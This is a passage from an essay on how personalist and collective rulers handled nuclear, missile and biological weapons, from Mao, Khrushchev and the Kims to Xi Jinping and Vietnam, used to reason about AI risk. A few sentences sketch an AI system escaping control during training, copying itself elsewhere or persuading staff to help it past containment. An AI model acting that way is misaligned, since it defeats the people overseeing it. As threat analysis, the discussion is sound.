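The datasets also omit the experience that may matter most: dealing with a dangerous technology that has failed. As a young naval officer in 1952, Jimmy Carter helped dismantle a damaged nuclear reactor at Chalk River in Canada. His hawkishness score includes his years in the navy but not his work on the reactor. If seeing combat makes leaders more careful about war, cleaning up after an accident might make them more careful about dangerous technology, but nobody has collected the data to test this.

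## Case histories: nuclear decisions under Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims

Histories of individual nuclear decisions fill some of the gaps in the statistics. For each ruler, it helps to ask who decided, who could object, how much risk he accepted, and how tightly he controlled the weapons once he had them.

Way and Weeks classify Mao Zedong as personalist but not Nikita Khrushchev. The three Kims who have ruled North Korea since 1948 fit the definition of personalist rule about as well as any leaders do. Historians can read notes of Soviet leadership meetings and some Chinese party documents, but North Korea has never opened its archives, so research on the Kims relies on laws, speeches and weapons tests.

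### Mao's reckless words and small arsenal

Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946 but soon wanted one. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to trace the origins of China's nuclear programme. In October 1954 Mao asked Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons. Surprised, Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on the economy and offered only a small research reactor. During the Taiwan crisis that winter, the United States threatened China with nuclear attack.

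On 15 January 1955 Mao met the party's Secretariat, a small group of top leaders, along with geology officials and the physicist Qian Sanqiang, who reported on the uranium that prospectors had found in China. Mao said that China could build the bomb with or without Soviet help, and the meeting approved a weapons programme. Two weeks later Premier Zhou Enlai spoke to the cabinet about the peaceful use of atomic energy (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session*, 1955).

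In *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (1956), Mao told the Politburo that anyone who really wanted the bomb should cut military and administrative spending from 30 to about 20 percent of the budget and build up the economy first. But guidelines from July 1958, quoted in The Defence Horizon Journal's *China's Nuclear Programme*, put the bomb ahead of all other construction projects. Mao's colleagues could argue about the cost, and in 1961, during a famine, senior officials debated whether to suspend the work. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers, and Mao sided with those who wanted to continue. The programme also risked war, because American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before they could produce a weapon.

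Mao made his most notorious remarks on nuclear war at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957. In *Mao Zedong’s Speech at the Moscow Conference of Communist and Workers’ Parties*, he guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said this was probably too low. He called the prospect very scary. But he said that even if half of humanity died, the other half would live under socialism, and the population would recover within a century.

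If Mao meant this, he put an extraordinarily low value on other people's lives. A ruler who thought this way might fear human extinction and still accept an AI catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions but left his cause victorious. However, Mao was describing a war that the other side had started, and in the same speech he asked for 15 years of peace. China had no nuclear weapons then, so sounding unafraid was one of its few ways to discourage an American threat. He was more candid at home during the next Taiwan crisis. In *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* (1958), he said that both the Americans and China feared war, and that the question was who feared it more.

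He had caused that crisis by shelling Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. His risk-taking slowed his own nuclear programme. According to Shen and Xia, the shelling convinced Khrushchev that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. In 1959 Khrushchev broke a promise to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home.

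China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement summarized in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the government pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. By common estimates, China had fewer than 200 warheads when Mao died in 1976, while the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000.

Control over the warheads was also tight, at least on paper. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* describes 1967 regulations that sent launch orders from the Central Military Commission, which Mao chaired, directly to the missile force and down to its battalions, bypassing the regional commanders who controlled other troops. Decades later, the commission still kept the warheads under a separate organization from the units that would fire them, according to research by Mark Stokes quoted in Arms Control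 Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010).

Poverty may explain some of the apparent caution in this record. China in the 1960s could not have built thousands of warheads, and a country with only a few had little to gain from using them first. Mao's government also took serious risks with the weapons it had. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across hundreds of miles of its own territory to check that the missile and warhead worked together. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao had started that year, then delayed the command system that the 1967 regulations required. In October 1969 Defence Minister Lin Biao put the armed forces on emergency alert for fear of a Soviet attack, and historians still disagree about whether Mao had approved the order.

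Xi Jinping has inherited both the central storage of warheads and the distrust of officers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) judges that his purge of the missile force's leaders makes it unlikely that the military would receive warheads under normal circumstances. But the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them ready for faster use. Xi can't keep warheads in central storage and also have missiles ready to launch within minutes, because those missiles need warheads already fitted, in the hands of the officers he has been purging.

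### Khrushchev and the launch-pad disaster

Khrushchev was in a hurry to get missiles that could reach the United States. In 1960 the most promising was the R-16. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who led the missile forces, and the designer Mikhail Yangel hoped to please Khrushchev with a successful launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, according to Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster*.

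In October the rocket stood fuelled on its pad with unresolved electrical faults. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* recounts that workers suggested draining the propellant before making repairs, but Nedelin refused. In RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, eyewitnesses recall at least two calls from the Kremlin on 24 October asking when the rocket would fly. After another delay, Nedelin went to the pad to see what was wrong. A stray command then ignited the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below it. *Nedelin catastrophe* gives a state commission's later count of 78 dead. Nedelin was among them, and the government announced that he had died in a plane crash.

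There is no sign that Khrushchev ordered anyone to skip a safety procedure, and he may not have known that there was a choice to make. A leader who makes his impatience clear can greatly increase the risk without deciding anything, because his subordinates choose the shortcuts for him.

Democracies can also rush dangerous projects. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and seven people died. A presidential commission published the causes within five months, whereas Soviet officials hid the causes of their 1960 rocket accident for decades. Soviet rocket engineers still learned from that accident, but people outside the programme could not ask whether other projects were being rushed in the same way. An AI company that rushed a dangerous training run could keep the result secret under either kind of government,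 unless the law required it to report accidents.

### Missiles in Cuba

The R-16 was still scarce in 1962, and the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States, but it had plenty of shorter-range ones. Khrushchev wrote in his memoir that the idea of putting some of these in Cuba came to him on a visit to Bulgaria that May, and that he discussed it several times with "the collective leadership". Garthoff warns in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that the memoir tells the story as Khrushchev wanted people to remember it.

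Notes from the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, broadly support him. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962) briefly records his proposal of 21 May to station Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly and announce them afterwards. He specified "Missiles under our command" and called the plan "an offensive policy". Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 32 (continued)* (1962) shows that the Presidium endorsed it three days later. The archive's editors take the need for a second meeting as a hint of resistance, although neither set of notes records an objection. Anastas Mikoyan, one of Khrushchev's closest colleagues, later said that he had argued against the idea.

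The men who could remove Khrushchev heard his plan to put missiles in Cuba and let it go ahead. Bad information contributed to the plan's failure. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who went to Cuba to inspect sites, reported that the missiles could be hidden there. American aircraft photographed them in October, before all of them were ready. Khrushchev had also assumed that President Kennedy would tolerate the missiles once they were in place.

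On the night of 22 October the Presidium met to await Kennedy's televised speech. The notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of 22-23 October 1962* (2022) show that at least nine men spoke. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky thought the speech was probably an election stunt and that any invasion was at least a day away. The Presidium had to decide what the Soviet commander in Cuba could do if the Americans landed. An early draft of his orders would have let him use every weapon he had, but the version sent that night excluded the nuclear ones. Fursenko (2006), in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, credits Mikoyan with a critical part in the meeting, where he manoeuvred carefully because the Presidium disliked open disagreement.

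Khrushchev increased his demands before backing down. *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows that on 27 October he dictated a letter offering to remove the missiles if the United States gave up its bases in Turkey and Pakistan. The letter he sent mentioned only Turkey. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without asking Moscow. The next morning, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

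Khrushchev's control over the weapons was looser than his words in May suggest. Cuba held nearly 100 smaller nuclear weapons as well as the warheads for the long-range missiles, and they went unfired mainly because officers far from Moscow obeyed orders. The lost plane showed that those officers might not always obey. Khrushchev did keep the weapons from his ally Fidel Castro. Castro had expected to keep the smaller ones, but in November Mikoyan refused to leave them with him.

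Khrushchev, who took the most dangerous nuclear gamble on record, therefore counts as an institutionalized leader by standard measures. His defeat of his main rivals in 1957 and dominance of the Presidium by 1962 are grounds for questioning those measures, but his colleagues could still remove him, as they did in 1964. Reclassifying him because of Cuba would also be circular. The case doesn't refute the statistics, which show only that personalist rulers are more likely to take risks. But as in Argentina's junta, colleagues who could remove the leader did not stop the gamble. Mikoyan's role in October is better evidence for the value of institutions, because he was an experienced colleague with his own standing and helped to limit the damage.

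Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev's political position also encouraged him to take risks in sharing nuclear technology. In their account, he gave China civilian nuclear aid in 1954 because he wanted Mao's backing in the struggle to succeed Stalin, and help with weapons in 1957 to reward Mao for supporting him against the rivals who had tried to depose him. The aid dwindled after his position became secure. A ruler who could ignore his colleagues would not have needed to trade nuclear technology for foreign support. Leaders might use advanced AI in the same way, selling or giving it to foreign allies whose support helps them at home.

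### The Kims and automatic retaliation

Kim Il Sung, North Korea's first ruler, sent scientists to train at Dubna, the Soviet-led research centre where many of China's nuclear physicists also worked. The country later built its own reactor at Yongbyon and joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs of hidden plutonium, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it took effect. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994. A deal that year froze the reactor. The deal collapsed in 2002, and Kim Jong Il took the country out of the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

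Outsiders can only guess who in Pyongyang could have objected. Way and Weeks connect the start of the weapons programme with Kim Jong Il's rise to power, and its acceleration with the fall of Saddam Hussein. They cite an estimate that North Korea was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2 percent of its economy, which is about the share the average country spent on its entire military. They also cite Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind's argument that the weapons help keep the army loyal. If so, the generals had reason to support the programme, and the Kims may have faced less opposition than one would expect from the cost.

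Kim Jong Un, who took over in 2011, carried out four of the six nuclear tests North Korea held between 2006 and 2017, and has launched far more missiles than his father and grandfather did. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons, with enough material produced each year for 7 to 18 more, and describes regular drills for nuclear strikes on South Korean airfields and ports. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports further launches on 3 October, of a missile linked to the country's hypersonic weapons, and on 12 October.

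In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on when it would use nuclear weapons. The new law allows their use in more circumstances than a 2013 law did (Panda 2022, *North Korea's New Nuclear Law Drives Nail in the Coffin of Denuclearization*). It gives Kim sole authority over nuclear use, but if an attack endangers his command, a strike must follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The purpose is to deter South Korea and the United States from trying to kill him, which they have rehearsed in exercises.

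According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the constitution adopted in March 2026 gives Kim command of nuclear forces, allows him to delegate a counterstrike, and ends the assembly's power to remove him from office. The earlier text, printed beside the new one in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*, mentioned only command of the armed forces in general. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presented automatic retaliation as new in 2026, but the words it quoted match the 2022 law.

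Nobody outside North Korea knows what "automatically" means in practice. It could mean that a machine launches the weapons, or that officers have sealed orders to follow if they lose contact with Kim Jong Un. Either would weaken his control at the most dangerous point in a crisis. Ellen Kim (2022) warns in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* that automation at lower levels of command could make a crisis less stable, since a broken telephone line might look like an attack.

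An example with invented numbers shows why a ruler might accept automatic retaliation. Suppose that in a crisis his enemies have a 20 percent chance of killing him with conventional missiles if his death would prevent nuclear retaliation. Making retaliation automatic deters them and cuts that chance to 5 percent, but the system has a 3 percent chance of firing by mistake, and he would not survive the response. His risk of death falls from 20 to 8 percent, while the risk of nuclear war rises from almost nothing to 8 percent. In Kim's case, this would mean giving up some personal control to improve his chance of survival, with other people bearing most of the added risk of nuclear war.

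### Risk in acquiring a weapon and control in holding it

The cases of Mao and the Kims suggest that personalist rulers accept great danger to get a powerful weapon, then guard their personal control over it. Researchers could test this pattern. If it holds, both predictions about AI could be partly right, because the same ruler would gamble during development and become cautious once he had the technology.

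These three cases can't establish how the type of rule affects a leader's appetite for risk. All three countries succeeded in building the bomb, so the cases leave out rulers such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, who took the risk of seeking one and never got it. The programmes were also connected, since Soviet scientists trained the Chinese and the North Koreans, and American threats influenced all three. None of the three countries fought a nuclear war, but that could be due to luck as much as to caution.

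The second half of the pattern, central control of the weapons, may have little to do with personalism. Harry Truman kept American bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, and China's later, less personalist leaders kept Mao's system of central control. Governments that were not dictatorships or one-man regimes have also planned for retaliation without the leader. Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system in the 1980s, under a party leadership that was far from one-man rule. A proper test would compare custody under every leader who has had nuclear weapons, but only about ten countries have ever had them.

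Even if the pattern is real, AI may not allow a ruler to separate the two stages. Mao could get most of the benefit of his bombs while keeping them locked in a mountain store, because a stored warhead still frightens enemies. An AI system has to run to be useful. A ruler who wants it to design weapons, watch officers or raise economic growth must connect it to people and machines, and each connection gives it more opportunity to do harm.

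The danger from AI could also come earlier, during development. Developing a nuclear weapon can kill people at the test site, as the R-16 missile did, or provoke an attack, but an unfinished weapon cannot destroy the world. A sufficiently capable AI system might escape control while its developers were still training or testing it, before the ruler had a finished product to guard. In that case, the ruler's willingness to gamble during development matters most, because caution afterwards would come too late.

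A ruler could still achieve some separation by keeping the most capable models at one guarded site, restricting who may use them, and forbidding any link to weapons. These measures resemble China's warhead storage and would work fairly well against thieves and disloyal officers. They would contain a disobedient AI only if it could not copy itself elsewhere or persuade the staff to help it. A ruler used to nuclear custody could easily miss this, because controlling a warhead is almost entirely a matter of deciding who may order its use.

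## Case histories: collective leadership in communist party-states

Communist party-states are useful for testing whether colleagues can restrain a leader, because several of them have moved between one-man rule and collective leadership under the same party. Comparing these periods within one country avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries.

### How a politburo can restrain its leader

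A party leader's colleagues can outvote him, insist on seeing the reports he sees, stop him from filling every post with his own followers, and remove him. These powers depend on each other, because members who know only what the leader tells them can't vote sensibly, and those who owe him their jobs seldom vote against him.

Majority voting prevents fewer mistakes when the voters rely on the same information. Suppose, for example, that each of nine politburo members has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project. If they judge it independently and the majority decides, the politburo makes the mistake only about 10 percent of the time. But if all nine trust a single report from the agency that wants the project, and such reports mislead 30 percent of the time, the risk is 30 percent, the same as if one member decided alone.

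Removing the leader is the hardest of the four, because a member who suggests it to the wrong colleague may lose his own job or his freedom. Even a majority may not be enough. In June 1957 the full members of the Soviet Presidium voted 7 to 4 against Nikita Khrushchev. He replied that only the Central Committee could dismiss him, and the army flew the committee's members to Moscow. They backed him, and most of the seven soon lost their posts.

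### The removal of Khrushchev

The men who removed Khrushchev in October 1964 had learned from that failure. Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny spent months sounding out Central Committee members. They also recruited the head of the KGB, the security service that supplied Khrushchev's bodyguards. A former guard warned Khrushchev's son of the plot, but Khrushchev asked Anastas Mikoyan to look into it and went on holiday. On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned Khrushchev at the Black Sea to call him back to Moscow, where his colleagues criticized him one after another for two days.

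Most of the charges against Khrushchev concerned his domestic rule. He had split the party's regional organizations into industrial and agricultural halves, started farming campaigns without preparation, insulted his colleagues and made decisions without them. But Aleksandr Shelepin, a former KGB chief, also accused him of gambling with the country's safety over Suez, Berlin and Cuba. The plotters had prepared a longer indictment in which they blamed him for bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war by sending missiles to Cuba, but they held it back. The speech to the Central Committee on 14 October dealt mainly with his failings at home.

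Khrushchev did not resist his removal, and the Central Committee accepted his resignation, officially because of his age and health. It also resolved that nobody should again lead both the party and the government. Khrushchev told Mikoyan that nobody could have asked Stalin to retire, and took credit for the change.

Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964 is the clearest case of a communist leadership ousting a ruler partly for recklessness. But his colleagues had endorsed the plan to put missiles in Cuba, and they removed him only two years after it failed. They may have cared more about their own jobs, since party rules he introduced in 1961 forced regular turnover in party committees.

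Expecting to be removed can deter a leader, and his removal can teach his successors a lesson, but it can't undo a catastrophe. Brezhnev never tried anything like the Cuban deployment, and he signed arms control agreements with the United States. However, the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew several times over while he was in power.

### Afghanistan and the secret biological weapons

In March 1979, after a mutiny in the city of Herat, Afghanistan's communist government asked for Soviet troops. The Politburo discussed the request over several days. Some members were at first inclined to help, but the Politburo refused after concluding that Soviet soldiers would have to fight the Afghan population.

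Nine months later a much smaller group reversed the decision. Hafizullah Amin had overthrown and killed the Afghan leader, whom Brezhnev had recently received in Moscow. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned Brezhnev in a private letter that Amin might turn to the Americans. Andropov and the defence and foreign ministers then agreed with Brezhnev, who was in poor health, to intervene. When the chief of the General Staff objected, they told him to leave policy to the Politburo.

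On 12 December 1979 a Politburo meeting approved sending troops to Afghanistan, in a handwritten resolution that referred to the country only as "A". Some absent members added their signatures afterwards. Premier Alexei Kosygin, who had argued in March against sending troops, did not attend. The war lasted nine years and killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers and perhaps a million Afghans.

Mostly the same men made both decisions under the same rules. In March, several of them examined the request and argued about it. In December, most of them ratified a plan based largely on the KGB's view of Amin. A collective leadership can therefore lose much of its value without any change in its membership or formal powers.

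The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse failure because it lasted about two decades. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the new programme operated through Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992.

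Smallpox could have spread back to the Soviet Union and killed the leaders' own families. The few leaders who knew about the programme apparently expected to control it, and many officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. Those who knew had little reason to object, since the programme did not threaten their positions, and their colleagues could not object to work they knew nothing about.

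By contrast, the American offensive programme ended because one man, President Richard Nixon, renounced biological weapons in 1969, after officials had reviewed the policy. A leader with concentrated authority who is well informed and wants to stop a dangerous project can do so, even when a committee would have let it continue.

The Soviet cases suggest that shared rule mainly protects the ruling group from its leader. It can also prevent a bad decision when several informed members disagree and feel able to say so. It does little to limit risks that all members want to take or that a few specialists control in secret. A secret military AI programme would resemble Biopreparat more than the Cuban deployment, because it could look like civilian research and its managers could justify it by pointing to a rival.

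### Collective leadership in China

After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping blamed China's disasters on the political system more than on Mao himself. In a 1980 speech that Shirk quotes, he warned that over-concentrated power leads to "arbitrary rule by individuals". Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, retirement ages and regular party meetings. But Deng ruled out a Western separation of powers, so nobody outside the party could enforce the new rules.

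The party never wrote down the retirement rules for its top leaders, who used them against rivals. In 1997 General Secretary Jiang Zemin removed a rival by setting a retirement age of 70 for the Politburo, then exempted himself at 71. In 2002 the leadership lowered the limit to 68, which forced out another popular figure.

China's top job changed hands peacefully twice. Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002, although he kept command of the military until 2004. His successor, Hu Jintao, gave up all his posts in 2012 and 2013. Shirk describes Jiang as the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or being deposed, although Vietnamese party leaders had retired in 1991 and 1997. Such handovers are still rare in dictatorships.

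The Central Committee formally elects the top leaders, but those leaders can dismiss its members from their regular jobs at will. Shirk calls this "reciprocal accountability" and compares it to the relationship between the pope and the cardinals, except that cardinals keep their vote until they are 80. The Central Committee met only seven times in Xi Jinping's first five years, which left it little opportunity to supervise the leaders. Before the 2007 and 2012 congresses it held straw polls on candidates for the leadership, and many people believe that Xi became Hu Jintao's successor because he did better than Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews, many of which he conducted himself.

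Collective leadership worked badly under Hu Jintao. Each member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Politburo, ran his own area of policy, and members avoided questioning each other for fear of splitting the leadership. Ministries and the army each had a patron on the committee who pressed for their interests. Czin adds that an unspoken agreement protected the most senior leaders from corruption charges, which kept the peace among them while corruption spread.

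Collective leadership would probably have stopped Hu from staking the country on a personal AI scheme. It would have been much less likely to question a dangerous programme run by the army or a ministry, because each had a protector at the top. Soviet leaders left their biological weapons programme alone for the same reason.

### How Xi dismantled it

Soon after taking power, Xi broke the agreement on corruption charges by going after retired leaders of the security services and the military. Czin regards this as a calculated gamble, since these were the party's most powerful institutions. The move frightened every official those leaders had promoted and made retirement more dangerous for Xi himself. Shirk argues that he has made too many enemies to leave office willingly, and a ruler who can't retire safely has less to lose from a desperate gamble.

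The removal of the presidential term limit in 2018 attracted more attention but changed less. The presidency is the least important of Xi's three main posts, and no written rule limited how long he could lead the party or the military. Czin's best guess is that Xi abolished the limit to show that he could.

The Politburo's membership mattered more, and Wu traces how it changed. Of the 25 members who took office in 2012, nine had links to Hu and eight to Jiang, while none was clearly Xi's protégé. After the 2017 congress, at least 12 were Xi's allies, which gave him roughly half the votes, counting his own. By 2022, almost no leaders had a power base independent of Xi. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, another senior figure, left the leadership that year although both were young enough to stay. General Zhang Youxia, an ally whose father had served with Xi's, stayed past the usual retirement age.

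Zhang also fell from power. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that he and General Liu Zhenli lost their seats on the state's military commission in August 2026. In September the Politburo expelled both men from the party. The official charges in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) include forming cliques, disloyalty and taking bribes for promotions.

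China's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions in October 2026, a record according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). The list in the meeting's communiqué, published in full in Chinese by TMTPost as *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), includes 16 cases that the military commission had investigated. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that 279 of the 376 members and alternates named in 2022 attended, or 74 percent. Attendance a year earlier was 84 percent, which the Egmont Institute described as the lowest relative turnout since 1976.

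### Two readings of Xi

On one reading, nothing in the party restrains Xi any longer. Nye (2026), in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China’s Top Leaders*, argues that Xi purges officials to show that he can dispose of anyone, not because he fears an opposition. In Nye's account, Xi probably let He Weidong and Miao Hua, two generals he had promoted, attack Zhang's network. When Zhang reportedly struck back with evidence of their crimes, Xi dropped them and then removed Zhang, who had become too powerful.

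Wu describes similar rivalry and explains why it does not threaten Xi. China's top officials come from different parts of his career, and each reports directly to him, not through the premier. They can advance by bringing him evidence against each other. Brezhnev and Podgorny had to trust dozens of colleagues not to inform on them, which would be much harder for plotters in Beijing today. Wu also expects less argument about policy under one-man rule, since officials compete for the ruler's favour and can't openly support a different course.

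On the other reading, the party's goals and organization still limit what Xi can do. Ajirotutu and colleagues describe the leader and the party "machine", by which they mean the whole party apparatus and not Weeks's type of regime, as dependent on each other, since he can govern only through its officials. Officials often resist quietly by complying only on the surface or doing nothing. Xi still follows many of the party's procedures. In Zhang's case, the military commission reported, the Politburo approved the expulsion and the Central Committee confirmed it. Czin finds elite politics less volatile than under Mao and the resulting policies less dangerous. He suggests that Xi, who lived through the Cultural Revolution, has rebuilt the system for control rather than upheaval.

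Zhang's fall is a fairly good test of the two readings. In July 2025, Ajirotutu and colleagues thought Xi appeared to rely heavily on Zhang. Many observers, Nye recalls, went further and saw Zhang as the one man able to stand up to Xi. If Zhang had been a check on Xi, removing him should have been difficult or damaging for Xi, but no visible resistance followed. Shirk suggested in 2018 that disappointed politicians might turn on Xi during his second term, and that did not happen either.

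The procedures are weak evidence of restraint, because no public record shows a party body refusing Xi anything important. The October communiqué calls for stricter rules on how leading officials use their power, but also for stronger central leadership under Xi. The rules therefore seem to bind everyone except the top leader, whom collective leadership was originally designed to constrain.

Quiet resistance limits what Xi can achieve, but it would not reliably make China's AI policy safer. An official who pretends to comply can slow a reckless programme, but he can just as easily ignore an order to test a system properly. The purges could make Xi more cautious for a time. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the purges have strengthened his control but raised doubts about whether the military is ready to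 fight. A ruler who doubts his army has a reason to postpone a war, although he might also see AI as a way to make up for lost commanders.

Most likely, Xi faces no checks on his decisions but depends on a party that carries them out unevenly. His goals may limit him more than his colleagues do. He wants the Communist Party to stay in power, so he has reason to fear both unrest and catastrophe, but nobody could hold him to that aim if he misjudged the danger.

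### Whether collective leadership was ever institutionalized

Joseph Torigian, a scholar of elite politics at American University, doubts that Xi had much collective leadership to dismantle. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), he argues that personal prestige, damaging information about rivals, and control of soldiers and police mattered more in the power struggles after Stalin and Mao than votes and policy debates, which did not settle them.

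Khrushchev's career fits this argument fairly well. He lost a vote in 1957 but survived with the army's help, and he fell in 1964 after the KGB had joined the plot. Deng's record in China fits too. He was never general secretary after he returned to power in the late 1970s, but he helped bring down two men who were.

If Torigian is right, Hu was a weak leader because he lacked prestige and control of the army, and the rules merely described an existing balance of power. Xi's successor could be as constrained as Hu, or as unchecked as Xi, without any change in the party's rules. But the rules would still have some value. In 1964 the plotters wanted the Central Committee's approval, and rules about who must approve a removal can help nervous colleagues act together. Hu's complete retirement suggests that norms also shaped behaviour for a while.

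The next test in China will be the succession. The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, and observers widely expect Xi to seek a fourth term. No civilian has served as vice-chairman of the military commission since Xi himself left that post in 2012, so nobody is receiving the usual preparation for the top job. Nye expects a fierce struggle when Xi leaves power, and thinks the winner will seek support by repudiating him. Wu expects the competition among Xi's followers to eventually produce a new oligarchy.

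A new oligarchy might bring back some restraint, but the leadership struggle preceding it could be the more dangerous period for AI. Contenders would have reason to seize any system that could watch or disarm their rivals, and none would yet have the authority to stop the others.

### Vietnam

Vietnam long shared power more widely than China by giving the posts of party leader, president, prime minister and head of the National Assembly to different people. Its Central Committee was also more assertive than China's, and in 2012 it refused a Politburo request to discipline the prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung. Unlike China, Vietnam wrote a limit of two consecutive terms for the party leader into the party's charter.

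These protections have weakened quickly. In 2021 the party made an exception to the term limit for its leader, Nguyen Phu Trong. An anti-corruption campaign forced out two presidents and the head of the National Assembly between January 2023 and April 2024. To Lam, who ran the police ministry that investigated many of the cases, became president in May 2024 and party leader that August, after Trong died. He gave up the presidency to an army general in October 2024, but he won a full term as party leader in January 2026 and became president again in April.

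Shirk partly blames China's return to one-man rule on its reliance on unwritten limits on top leaders, but Vietnam's party set aside a written limit. Control of the police seems to have mattered more, as Torigian would expect. To Lam has had much less time than Xi to replace the people who could oppose him, and the army still has its own leaders in the Politburo. If the Central Committee refused him something important, as it refused the Politburo in 2012, that would be good evidence that Vietnam still has a check on its leader that China has lost.

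## Decision records: what subordinates tell a personalist ruler

A ruler whom nobody can overrule still depends on other people to tell him what is happening. If he punishes those who bring bad news, they will hide it, soften it or stop looking for it. He may then take a large risk that he would have refused if he had known its size.

### The dictator's dilemma

Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its best-known form in 1998, calling it the dictator's dilemma. Subjects who fear a ruler hide what they think of him, so a more powerful ruler knows less about his enemies and has more reason to be afraid. Nicolae Ceaușescu is a standard example. In December 1989, four days before his death, he addressed a crowd that party officials had gathered in Bucharest, and film of the event shows his shock when people jeered.

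Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator’s dilemma?*, examine whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows. Repression hides discontent, but it also makes discontent cheaper to crush, because the security forces are already in place. In their model, a popular ruler always sees signs of public support. An unpopular one sees false signs of support with probability q, which rises with repression. If p was the chance that he was popular to begin with, the chance after a show of support is

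p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The ruler's opponents see only the signs he sees. A rebellion succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not called out his forces. Calling them out is easier in a more repressive state.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. The ruler starts with a 40 percent chance of being popular, and he has just seen a show of support. His opponents rebel if they think there is more than a 30 percent chance that he is unpopular. Staying in power is worth 100 to him if he gives up nothing to do so.

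| Repression | Chance of false support (q) | Chance that he is popular | Value of calling out his forces | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 77% | 15 | Nobody rebels, and he does nothing |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 40 | He does nothing, opponents rebel, and he falls 43% of the time |
| High | 90% | 43% | 80 | He calls out his forces and survives |

The dilemma is therefore real, but the ruler in the middle row is in more danger than the most repressive one. The most repressive ruler distrusts all cheers and pays for protection he may not need, while the ruler in the middle row trusts them just enough not to pay. Holding a rigged election that he could still lose would raise his chance of survival from 57 to about 82 percent, because a victory would persuade his opponents to stay at home. Gehlbach and colleagues show that having this option can lead a ruler to choose more repression.

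The solution in the bottom row works against rebels because a ruler can deter them without knowing who they are, but it does not carry over to AI. The equivalent precaution against a hidden fault in an AI system is to hold the system back whatever the engineers report. Repression does not reduce the military and economic gains the ruler gives up by doing so. A repressive ruler would therefore have the poor information that Wintrobe describes without the compensating advantage that Gehlbach and colleagues add.

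Some dictatorships work hard to learn bad news. Martin Dimitrov argues that communist regimes are adept at measuring discontent through the party, state security and internal journalism, according to a summary by the National Committee on United States–China Relations. But those channels mostly carry news about citizens. An official risks less by reporting that farmers are angry than by reporting that the ruler's favourite project is failing.

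### Saddam Hussein's files and tapes

The best records of advice to a personalist ruler come from Iraq, because American forces captured them in 2003. *Saddam's Delusions*, a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes a secret two-year study for the US military that drew on interviews with dozens of captured leaders and on hundreds of thousands of official documents.

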